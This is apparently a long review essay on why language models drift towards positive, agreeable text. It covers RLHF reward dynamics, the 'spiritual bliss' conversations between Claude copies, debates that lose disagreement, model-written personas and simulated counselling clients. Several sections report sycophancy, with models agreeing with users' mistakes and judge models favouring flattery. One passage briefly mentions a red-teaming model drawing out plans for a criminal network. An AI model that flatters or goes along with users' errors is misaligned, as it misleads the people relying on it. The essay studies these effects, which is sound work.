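In one HH-RLHF pair that Oprea and Bâra discuss, the more cheerful answer was rejected. A user writes that getting drunk makes them feel much better. The rejected answer says that the assistant is "glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake", which is bad advice. The chosen answer suggests that the user drinks to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness. It is soothing and constructive, and it steers the conversation towards a healthy resolution. A sentiment score might miss that quality entirely, but a model trained on many such choices could plausibly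 learn to write characters who take deep breaths and talk through their problems.

To test whether a trait itself raises an answer's reward, researchers have to change only that trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five traits, including jargon, length and flattery. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of the trait, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any general polish from rewriting would affect both. For each trait, people judged 100 pairs, with three judges per pair.

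For flattery, people chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and reward models were close to that rate. Chat models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Preference pairs labelled by such a judge could therefore train a model to favour flattery, even though people in this test showed no overall preference for it.

The five traits did not include hopefulness. The same method could produce the two matched versions of the quarrel that the reader studies lacked, and both people and reward models could then judge them.

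### Why agreement with users grows

For sycophancy, researchers have followed the chain from raters to the trained model much further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the same rule as above and ask when training makes a model agree more often with a user's mistake. Call exp(reward / β) the weight of an answer. They prove that agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. (They define β the other way up, so a large value in their paper means strong pressure. The formulas here keep the earlier definition.) If p is the share of answers that agreed before training, then:

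change in share = p × (1 − p) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / average weight of all answers

The proof works for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, so it also covers hopeful endings. In the earlier example, p is 0.6, the weights are 7.4 and 1, and the average weight is 4.8. The change is about 0.32, from 60% to 92% as before. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always does the same thing. The change is therefore very small for a fact that the model states almost every time, but it can be large for a story that the model ends in either of two ways about equally often.

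When β is large, comparing average rewards is enough to tell which kind of ending training will favour. When β is small, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few excellent answers can outweigh a poor average. Suppose 60% of a model's endings are hopeful and the rest are open. One hopeful ending in ten is superb and earns a reward of 2, the other nine earn 0, and every open ending earns 0.3. Open endings earn more on average, at 0.3 against 0.2, but with β at 0.25, training would still raise the share of hopeful endings to more than 99%, and nearly all of those would be superb.

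In that example the reward could be a fair measure of quality, and hopeful endings would take over only because the best stories happened to be hopeful. Training can therefore amplify positivity whether or not the reward model rewards it for its own sake, though how to fix the problem depends on which is the case. If Christian and colleagues are right that reward models distinguish more finely among positive texts, happy endings would be especially likely to get the highest scores.

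Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they collected 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the correcting answers did on the rest.

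They then tested whether these averages predict behaviour, using *best-of-N* sampling. A model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept, so a larger N selects more strongly for high reward. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The reward gap therefore predicted the direction of change, as expected from the theory. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the earlier fine-tuned version.

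The reason raters reward agreement is less certain. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or that the rater may hold the same mistaken belief as the person who wrote the prompt. They conjecture that the problem is worse when that person also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

These experiments concern agreement with users, not between characters. The mathematics also applies to fiction, but the reward gaps would have to be measured again. This would mean generating 64 reconciliations and 64 unresolved endings for the same story and seeing which ones the reward models score higher. The experiment would be inexpensive to run with public reward models, and it would provide better evidence about tidy endings than any of the sentiment averages do.

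### Summaries that lost their emotion

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) found that summaries became more neutral after preference tuning, which suggests that it does not simply favour cheerful text. They trained two open models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with either reinforcement learning or DPO. Their main measure was the variance of sentiment scores, which is high when summaries range from very positive to very negative and low when most are near neutral.

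After fine-tuning alone, the variance was 0.210. Reinforcement learning reduced it to between 0.184 and 0.073, depending on β, and DPO reduced it to between 0.168 and 0.141. Three people who compared 50 pairs also found the summaries from reinforcement learning more neutral. In one example, a summary that would have called a situation "deeply concerning" states the facts plainly instead.

Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which is odd because that penalty pulls the model back towards the fine-tuned version, whose summaries were more emotional. By the rule above, a larger β should keep more of the emotion, but they found the opposite, with the least variance at the largest β. They don't explain the contradiction, which could point to something unusual in how they ran the training.

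The paper's other evidence against the penalty is that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the "negative attribution" on emotional words. But the positive and negative shares add up to 100% separately for each part of the training objective. The 82% therefore means that most of the penalty's own influence on those words was negative, not that the penalty caused 82% of the suppression. The reward model's influence was also mostly negative, at 58%.

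So the loss of emotion is better supported than the explanation for it. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports the same shift towards neutral summaries, and its attribution analysis also assigns most of that shift to the KL penalty. If that analysis counts shares in the same way, it has the same weakness.

Commercial products show a similar pattern. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined news summaries from three browsers with built-in AI. On average, 34.8% of negative articles got a more neutral summary, while 8.8% of neutral articles got a more negative one. The summaries reduced fear in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and added it to 11.7% of those that didn't. Preference tuning may not be the reason. Any short summary drops some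 of the language that makes an article angry or frightening, so a human editor's might also be more neutral.

Like Olmo 3's stories, these summaries became calmer without becoming warmer. The source text may partly explain this for the summaries. A cheerful summary of a grieving person's post would be wrong, and most raters would reject it, so the safest change to a painful passage is to make it neutral. A new story has no source text to contradict, so a rater can't mark a happy ending as an error.

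## Models in conversation with each other

When two models talk to each other, almost nothing fixes the tone except what they have already written, whereas a summary has to match its source and a continuation has to follow from somebody's opening. Suppose one copy of a model plays Marta and another plays her brother Piet. If Piet's first reply is slightly more apologetic than a real brother's would be, the copy playing Marta gives a softer answer, and the copy playing Piet then responds to that softer answer.

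### Small talk and debate questions

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* used 4,400 conversations and found that simulated chats scored higher on VADER than human ones. Eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek each played all the participants in their own chatrooms. Every participant had a social role, such as a marketing coordinator in a suburb. Participants took turns in a fixed order, and at each turn they could write two or three sentences or stay silent.

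The models also used fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. This is more striking than it sounds, because 30 of the 50 topics in each condition were debate questions, such as whether national security requires government surveillance. The people in the human chats were only swapping invented personal details or discussing articles about sport and entertainment, and they still sounded more argumentative. (Negation is a crude sign of dissent, though, since "I don't have any pets" counts too.)

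The simulated chats were more positive than people's but less emotional, since people used more emotional words of all kinds.

The disagreement result is more reliable than the sentiment result. The software that counted words of disagreement reports them as a share of all words, so the length of a message hardly matters. VADER adds up its word scores before fitting the total into a range from −1 to 1, so a long message usually gets a more extreme score than a short one with the same mix of words. A line of human small talk is often shorter than the two or three sentences the models wrote, so length alone could explain some of the models' extra positivity.

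Only OpenAI's o3 matched the tone of the human chats in TopicalChat, the collection based on articles, and it was still more positive than the chats in the other collection. Both o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem before answering, were less positive than the other six models. The researchers suggest that reasoning interrupts the tendency to please people. That may be right, but reasoning models also go through different post-training, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

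### A feedback loop that levels off

A toy model shows how agents in a group could amplify each other's optimism, as the researchers warn (the numbers are invented). Let tone run from −1 to 1, and let each message keep 0.8 of the previous message's positivity and add 0.1:

new tone = 0.8 × previous tone + 0.1

A conversation that opens at a neutral 0 rises to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.24 over the first three replies, and reaches about 0.45 after ten. One that opens with a quarrel at −0.5 becomes positive at the fourth reply and reaches 0.39 after ten. One that opens with gushing at 0.9 falls toward 0.5. All of them approach 0.5 because the reply to a message at 0.5 is also at 0.5 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5).

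The endpoint is the amount added divided by the share lost each time, here 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. A lean of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a single reply, ends up five times as large. If speakers kept 0.9 of the previous tone, the endpoint would be 1, the top of the scale. Imitation alone isn't enough to make a conversation cheerful, because if speakers added nothing, every conversation would fade to neutral, however much they copied each other.

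The chatroom study's main evidence for amplification is a test of group size. The researchers varied the number of participants from 2 to 32, using only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Above five participants, the tone became steadily more positive. The researchers suggest that a larger group develops a collective bias towards politeness.

A simpler explanation is that larger groups had longer conversations. Groups of up to five stopped at 30 messages, but groups of eight could write 50 and groups of 32 could write 150. The tone starts to rise at the same group size as the message limit. In the toy model, the number of speakers makes no difference, because each message responds only to the one before it. Starting from neutral, the average tone would nevertheless rise from 0.42 over 30 messages to 0.48 over 150, because a longer conversation has a larger share of late, cheerful messages. Comparing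 only the first 30 messages from every group would show whether group size also matters.

### "Spiritual bliss"

The best-known case of two models encouraging each other comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. The company connected two copies of the model and told them little except that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. Then they thanked each other profusely. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages.

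Across 200 such conversations, "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and "love" appeared in 95% of them. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a state that conversations tend to move towards and stay in. It reports that it did not train the model to behave this way.

The same state also appeared in automated safety tests in which Claude had a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, so the lack of a task in the prompt doesn't fully explain it. About 13% of those test conversations reached it within 50 turns. In one, another model was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude went from plans for a criminal network to verses about a gateless gate. The prompt could still explain the philosophy, since two AI systems with no task might be expected to talk about being AI systems.

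Anthropic also let the two copies end the conversation at any time. They usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the chanting or the silence. Much of a 30-turn conversation therefore comes after the point where the copies would have stopped, which may be partly why it becomes strange. The seven-turn version is more relevant to ordinary simulations, and it resembles the brass key ending in that both sides express warmth and have nothing left to say.

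Two Anthropic researchers, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, discussed the pattern with the magazine *Asterisk* in *Claude Finds God*. Bowman said that when the models talk about a subject, they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the conversation and then drift into bliss. He had also written prompts to encourage the ominous, prophetic conversations between models that people were posting online, but got almost none. He broadly accepted the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that fine-tuning leaves a slight lean towards warmth and curiosity, which fifty rounds of replies amplify through the same feedback loop.

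Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other's enthusiasm, the conversation should become more and more manic, but long runs calm down until there may be many empty messages and then a single candle emoji. The toy model shows that a loop can level off, but it moves steadily towards its endpoint, so it can't produce a peak of excitement followed by calm. It also doesn't explain the changes of subject. Fish was surprised that the same theme appeared nearly every time, when the model must have many other slight tendencies that could have grown instead. The feedback loop is a reasonable explanation for why these conversations become warm, but not for why they become mystical.

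### Newer models, and what they say about the world

In November 2026, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, reported a similar experiment with models from several companies. Two copies of a model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt much like Anthropic's. Four models reached the blissful phases in the first half of the conversation and did not leave them: Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly stayed out of them. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned the phases, including those of its own conversations.)

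So the pattern isn't particular to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's own models differ from one another. Anyone proposing a general pull towards spiritual bliss would have to explain why three of the seven models mostly didn't show it under nearly the same conditions.

The same study gives reason to doubt that cheerful conversation reflects an optimistic outlook. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, in the sense of having intentions. On all four scales, the models scored lower on average than 5,171 people who had taken the same test. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three scales and just below it on "enticing". The post-trained version scored lower than the base version on "good", "safe" and "alive".

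This is the opposite of what happened with book reviews, which became more positive after post-training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may come to describe the world as more dangerous. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the people in the comparison were mostly Americans who had chosen to take part. Still, a model can apparently write warm messages and rate the world as less safe than people do.

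When the researchers placed a finished self-play conversation before the questionnaire, the models' scores rose on all four scales, towards the human range. The open-ended prompt alone raised them somewhat, and adding the conversation raised them further. This fits the feedback loop, since a model that has just written thirty friendly messages continues in the same tone when it answers a questionnaire.

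### Debates that lose their disagreement

Two copies of a model with complete freedom have no reason to argue. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies debates in which the speakers are given opposing positions. Ko and Geiping chose 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty, and ran debates of 20 turns. They told one speaker that it believed in the proposal and the other that it believed the opposite, with reasons for each side. Some debates were between two copies of one model and others between different models.

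A judge model then scored every message. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement with the previous message across all the conversations rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Direct rebuttals fell from about 16% to 6% of what the speakers did, and positivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.16 to 0.48.

Debates become nicer on average, but the separate figures for six of the models are less uniform. The table shows the change from the first three turns to the last three. Flattery, also scored from 0 to 1, means praise for the other speaker or the conversation itself.

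| | Agreement | Positivity | Flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.36 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.53 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.37 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.61 | 0.34 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.17 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.35 → 0.15 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.40 → 0.28 |

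All six models became more agreeable. Only the first three became much more positive, and only those three flattered more as the debate went on. Nvidia's Nemotron agreed with nearly everything from the start, but its tone was no warmer at the end. The models therefore seem to share a tendency to agree but differ in how positive they become.

One of the debates about school uniforms, between Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini, became increasingly warm. Gemini opened with mild appreciation and GPT-4o mini returned it. Before long, each was calling the other's dedication inspiring and adding little about uniforms.

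A speaker can agree with the last message without changing its mind, so Ko and Geiping also had the speakers fill in a questionnaire about the topic after each turn. In debates between different models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards the middle from whichever side they started on. GPT sometimes went further and ended up supporting the proposal it was supposed to oppose. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout, even as its messages became more agreeable. A researcher who uses such debates to study how opinions change could therefore draw different conclusions from the questionnaire and the transcript.

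Agreement clearly rose, but the study has no human debates for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the rise is peculiar to models. People who had to argue about school uniforms for 20 turns might also run out of objections and become polite. The models also had instructions to contribute thoughtfully to a discussion forum, not to win, which makes compromise more natural.

### Does every model have its own endpoint?

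Ko and Geiping's main claim is that a model talking to itself ends up with its own characteristic content and style, whatever the topic. To test this, they converted each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content and style had similar numbers. They subtracted the average for each topic, so that debates about zoos wouldn't cluster just because they mention animals, and then compared the last messages of the conversations.

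Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence for the claim than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints. They take a ratio above 1 as a sign of separation, and the models' ratios range from 1.5 to 4.1. But the distance between two scattered sets of points includes the scatter of both sets, so the ratio would be above 1 even if both sets had the same centre.

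In a more informative test, the researchers measured whether endpoints lie closer to others with the same label than to those with a different one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by topic scored −0.03 and grouping by model 0.07, which is low, but when they shuffled the model labels at random, they almost never got a score that high. The endpoints also looked much the same when they repeated some debates, and models still moved apart when neither speaker had a side to defend. So the models do seem to have their own endpoints, but these are loose regions that partly overlap.

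In the transcripts, two copies of GPT-4o mini discussing medical marijuana end by praising each other's commitment. Nemotron repeats slogans about violent video games, and GPT-4.1 nano produces near-identical paragraphs about responsible citizens. Claude Haiku stops discussing New Year's resolutions and writes that the conversation has fallen into a pattern. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the late messages include "Stillness shared" and "Here", similar to what Anthropic saw in Claude Opus 4.

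Most of these endings are repetitive, but only some are cheerful. In later turns, the wording of consecutive messages by GPT, Gemini and Nemotron overlapped by roughly 67% to 85% on a standard measure. For Claude and Grok, the overlap rose only from about 13% to 20%.

When two different models debated, they usually ended up closer together than their separate endpoints, by 24% on average. They didn't meet in the middle, however. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partner's endpoint, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. (The figure for GPT-4.1 nano comes from a single partner, the closely related GPT-4o mini.)

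The toy model can reproduce this if the speakers differ in how much they imitate. Suppose a stubborn speaker keeps 0.2 of the previous message's tone and adds 0.4, while an impressionable one keeps 0.8 and adds nothing. The stubborn speaker settles at 0.5 when talking to a copy of itself, and the impressionable one settles at 0. When they talk to each other, they settle at about 0.48 and 0.38, so nearly all the change is in the impressionable speaker's tone.

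A model that keeps its own style in conversation doesn't always make its partners warmer. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, and their positivity was 0.18 lower than when they talked to copies of themselves. With GPT-4o mini as a partner, it was 0.13 higher. If every character in a simulated town runs on the same model, their conversations will repeatedly end up where that model's conversations usually do. Using several models would give more variety, but the result could depend heavily on which ones are included.

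Disagreement fades as models talk to each other, which happened with all six models in the table. Their conversations also drift towards habits that vary from model to model, and gratitude is one of the more common ones. The "utopian" chatroom shows both changes, because most of the models in that study wrote in a friendly style and were reluctant to disagree.

### Cheerful people on paper

The choice of speakers can make a simulation too positive before anybody speaks. Often a model makes this choice by writing *personas*, short descriptions of invented people. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to produce about a million personas, in four versions with increasing amounts of model-written detail.

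The first version had only an age, a sex, a race and a US state, drawn from census data without a model. In the second, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists. The third also included subjective details, such as political views and hobbies, and in the fourth the model wrote a free description. The more the model added, the more positive the text became. The free descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and largely left out hardship.

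Some increase in positive wording is unavoidable, because "Female, 38, Ohio" has no tone and almost any description of a life will contain a few pleasant words. Measuring positivity bias would require comparing the free descriptions with what people write about themselves. The lack of hardship is more telling. A persona for Marta would probably mention her love of travel and her close-knit family, but not that she is no longer speaking to her brother.

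Li, Chen and colleagues then had models answer questions as these people, starting with how they would vote in presidential elections. The simulated results were closest to the real ones when the descriptions contained only census facts. As the amount of model-written detail grew, the simulated electorate moved left. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form descriptions and then voted as the people described, the Democratic candidate won every state in 2024. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the models had past results to learn from.

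Personas with more detail were also more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no answers from real people to these questions, so they can't show that the shift is an error. They did have the public's answers to 500 questions from real opinion surveys, and the personas' answers matched these more or less closely depending on the type of persona.

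They suggest that the positive, emotional descriptions help cause the skew, but the experiment doesn't isolate tone. In the third version, the model also fills in a field for political affiliation. If it writes too many Democrats, it will get too many Democratic votes, whatever the tone of the descriptions. The skew can also go the other way: one chat model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. A cleaner test would give the same persona, with the same politics, either a happy or an unhappy life and see whether the vote changes.

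The jobs in the chatroom study were also skewed, although the prompt had asked for ordinary people who reflected the real distribution. About 40% of the world's workers have elementary jobs or work in farming, forestry or fishing, but such people made up at most 6.4% of the roles that any model invented. Professionals are about 10% of the real workforce but made up between 27% and 62% of the roles. The researchers found that professionals also account for 52% of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of digitised books, so the models may have inherited much of this bias from human writing, unlike their bias towards happy endings.

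*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compared models' personas with real people, which the other persona study did not do. A sociologist wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. Seven models answered them as, for example, a Muslim, a woman or a supporter of one of the two main parties, and Bangladeshis who identified with those groups answered the same questions. On a scale of word happiness from 1 to 9, the models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's 5.60. The models wrote more about "harmony", "rights" and "support", and less about "violence", "failure" and "corruption".

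Word counts can mislead here too. "Liberation" is one of the happy words that raised the models' average, but in Bangladesh it is also part of the name of the 1971 war of independence. The models' shortage of negative words is harder to dismiss, since they and the people answered the same questions, many of them about coups, assassinations and communal violence. Readers also rated the people's answers more credible, at 6.2 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for GPT-5, one of the better models on that measure. A pollster who used these personas instead of people would learn too little about what people are angry about.

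## Simulated counselling and emotional support

Developers train and test support chatbots on counselling conversations written by language models, and student counsellors practise on simulated clients. These clients nearly always begin unhappy. In some collections the large majority end up happy, but in others hardly any feel better, which we would not expect if models made everything too positive.

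*Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns. It compared human conversations with four published synthetic collections and four sets generated for the study (the baseline, zero-shot and dual-agent sets in the table). The human conversations came from ESConv, a set of 1,300 text chats in which people discuss a personal problem with online workers trained in emotional support. A language model labelled the emotion in every message.

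| | Written by | Begin negative | End positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESConv | People | 95.2% | 67.3% |
| PsyChain | Several cooperating models | 96.8% | 88.2% |
| SimPsyDial | Two models, one per speaker | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| CACTUS | One model for both speakers | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Zero-shot | One model for both speakers | 98.3% | 60.8% |
| Baseline, one model | One model for both speakers | 100.0% | 48.3% |
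| PsychEval | One model for both speakers | 73.3% | 48.0% |
| Dual agent | Two models, one per speaker | 97.4% | 19.5% |
| Baseline, two models | Two models, one per speaker | 99.7% | 7.2% |

Three of the eight synthetic sets end positively more often than the human chats, and five do so less often. So synthetic counselling isn't always too positive, and the instructions probably explain much of the difference.

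In both SimPsyDial and the set with 7.2% positive endings, one model played the client and another the counsellor. SimPsyDial's developers didn't instruct the client to resist. Late in the session, their counsellor asked the client to sum up what had improved, and the software ended the conversation once the counsellor said goodbye. Gong and colleagues, who produced the other set, told their client to doubt suggestions, avoid jumping to solutions and "stay with the emotion". They also told the counsellor to hold back advice and reassurance early on. In 57% of the resulting conversations, the client's mood stayed negative, neutral or positive throughout. The two projects also used different models and client histories, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

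The human figure may overstate how many clients felt better. Gratitude counts as a positive emotion, and it was the second most common label for clients in the human chats. A chat in which the client feels no better but types "thanks for listening" would probably count as ending positively.

A simulated person can also dwell on distress more than a real one. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people talking to a chatbot about a difficult period, and compared these conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Another model looked for evidence of 21 personal facts and found about nine per conversation in both groups, but the mix of facts differed. It could estimate how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated conversations and 27% of the real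 ones, and the person's age in 47% of the simulated conversations and 88% of the real ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model playing a distressed patient puts the symptoms first, while real people reveal them gradually and mention their lives in passing. Their sample may add to the gap, because they deliberately drew two thirds of the simulated people from those with moderate or serious distress. The figures also measure what people talk about, not how gloomy they sound. Still, a model made difficulty very prominent when asked to play someone in difficulty, whereas the personas left out hardship when models described ordinary people.

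### When relief arrives

Two conversations can end equally well but differ greatly in the middle, so Gong and colleagues gave each client message a distress score from 0 to 1. They counted a message as *recovered* if it scored 0.33 or below, a range that covers feelings such as hope and gratitude.

Suppose Marta texts a support line about the sale of her mother's house. Her first five messages each score 0.8 for distress. The sixth is hopeful and scores 0.3, and the last four score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Her *recovery onset*, the position of the first recovered message, is a little past the middle. Two of the four later messages are recovered, so her *persistence* is 50%. Her distress falls by 0.5 from the first message to the last, and 0.2 of that fall comes in the last two messages, so the share of relief in the final fifth is 40%.

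Marta is fairly typical of the people in the human chats, where the average onset was 0.56, persistence was 53%, and about half of the relief came in the final fifth.

In some synthetic collections, the client improves in a predictable way. For CACTUS, before the model wrote the first line, it received the healthier thought that the client was supposed to reach. In SimPsyDial, two distressed messages followed by a positive one made up 13.7% of all sequences of three consecutive client messages, compared with 7.8% in the human chats.

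The synthetic conversations were also more alike than the human ones. Gong and colleagues sorted the distress curves into five shapes, and no shape accounted for more than 30% of the human chats. In PsyChain, 57% of conversations showed the same steady decline from high distress. In the two-model baseline, 93% showed high distress that never resolved, so these conversations were uniform without being cheerful.

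People who act out a counselling session to teach a method may also produce a narrow range of conversations. AnnoMI, one of the comparison sets, consists of demonstrations that people performed for training videos, and its curves varied less than SimPsyDial's.

### Does the counsellor make a difference?

A client can also improve at a set pace, regardless of what the counsellor writes. To detect this, Gong and colleagues looked at runs of three messages, from the client, the counsellor and the client again. They classed the client's distress as low, medium or high and the counsellor's message as one of eight strategies, such as a question, a suggestion or reassurance. They then calculated the *conditional mutual information*, in bits, which measures how much the strategy helps to predict the client's next level of distress when the current level is known.

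Suppose Marta is very distressed. The counsellor asks a question half the time and makes a suggestion the other half, and her next message is calmer half the time. If she is always calmer after a suggestion and never after a question, the strategy perfectly predicts whether her reply is calmer and scores 1 bit. If she is calmer half the time after either, it scores 0 bits. The human chats scored 0.039 bits, which in this example would mean she is calmer after 62% of suggestions and 38% of questions. So even between people, a single message is only modestly connected to what comes next.

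The 0.039 is corrected for timing. Counsellors tend to ask questions early and make suggestions late, and clients tend to feel better late, so suggestions would appear to help even if clients ignored them. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the counsellors' messages among moments when clients were equally distressed and equally far through the conversation, and subtracted the average score of the shuffled versions from the original score.

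SimPsyDial scored 0.016 bits. PsyChain and the dual-agent set scored about 0.004, which in Marta's case would mean 54% and 46%. CACTUS and PsychEval came close to the human score, at 0.040 and 0.034. But in those two sets one model wrote both speakers from a plan, so it could insert a suggestion because the client was about to improve. When the researchers used the counsellor's emotion instead of the strategy, all eight synthetic sets scored clearly below the human chats.

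The performed demonstrations scored only 0.012 for strategy, so a weak connection isn't a sure sign of machine authorship. The measure also can't show cause, because a counsellor who makes suggestions to people who are already improving would raise the score without helping anyone.

### Asking for a more realistic recovery

Gong and colleagues next tried to close these gaps by adding instructions. For each feature they wanted to change, GPT-4o wrote 100 conversations from the original prompt and 100 from a version with an extra passage. In one passage, they wrote that the client shouldn't recover merely because the conversation was nearing its end, that improvement should build up over several messages, and that the ending didn't have to be hopeful. In others, they asked for a wider mix of strategies, or for a client whose feelings depended on how fitting the counsellor's last message was.

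The researchers repeated the experiment with three newer models. The arrows show the change from the original prompt to the extended one.

| | Human chats | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive endings | 67.3% | 53% → 58% | 70% → 71% | 64% → 71% | 44% → 51% |
| Recovery onset | 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
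| Share of relief in final fifth | 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Persistence | 53.4% | 40.7% → 46.4% | 16.8% → 19.7% | 19.6% → 27.7% | 24.0% → 27.1% |
| Strategy predicts next state (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 |
| Emotion predicts next state (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 |
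| Change in distress per counsellor message | −0.041 | −0.009 → −0.009 | −0.009 → −0.009 | −0.012 → −0.012 | −0.009 → −0.009 |

GPT-4o's clients began to recover much too early, and the instructions closed 40% of the gap with the human figure. They did not usefully change when recovery began in the newer models. Two of these were already fairly close to the human figure, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved away from it. But in all four models, the share of relief that came in the final fifth of the conversation moved towards the human level.

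Newer models' clients relapsed more than GPT-4o's, but their conversations were more uniform, so their recoveries weren't more lifelike overall. Under the original prompt, the most common of the five shapes covered 72% of GPT-6.1 Sol's conversations, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's. Adding a passage that varied the clients' circumstances, such as how many coping resources they had, reduced these shares to 60% and 36%.

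Responsiveness barely changed. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 0.007 to 0.013 bits. That closes almost a fifth of the gap, but Gong and colleagues count it as no improvement. None of the newer models closed more than about a tenth of the gap.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than the two above it. The prompt required 60 to 80 messages, while the human chats averaged about 30. If two clients feel equally relieved by the end, the one in the longer conversation will show less relief per message.

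The original prompt also set a timetable, with a long exploration phase and no wrapping up before message 60, and the added passages didn't remove it. A model can't easily keep to a schedule while letting the client react freely. The experiment covered only conversations in which one model writes both sides. It shows that an extra paragraph in the prompt doesn't make such conversations responsive, but a differently built simulator might produce responsive ones.

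### Clients who give in too soon

Counsellors who have worked with simulated clients mostly complain that the clients are too easy. *Scaffolding Empathy* (Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore, 2025) tested SimPatient, a program for practising motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. Eighteen professional and student counsellors each had three ten-minute sessions with a simulated patient who drank too much. The counsellors found the patients generally believable, but several wanted more resistance. One professional mentioned "the perfection of the client", and a student remarked that real patients relapse more often. Some also noticed that the patient couldn't lie convincingly about what it had done between sessions.

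Steenstra and colleagues link this eagerness to training on human feedback, but they cite earlier research for the link and did not test it. Gong and colleagues found a wide range of endings, which suggests that the program's own prompts could matter just as much.

The experts in a Japanese study had similar complaints. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had 15 counselling experts rate 18 sessions about problems at work, in which models played both counsellor and client. The experts gave the clients an average of 4.65 out of 10 for naturalness. They commented that the clients accepted suggestions without qualification, showed little hesitation or negative feeling, and ended the session in formulaic ways. Claude 3 Opus played all the clients in April 2024, so the ratings may not apply to current models.

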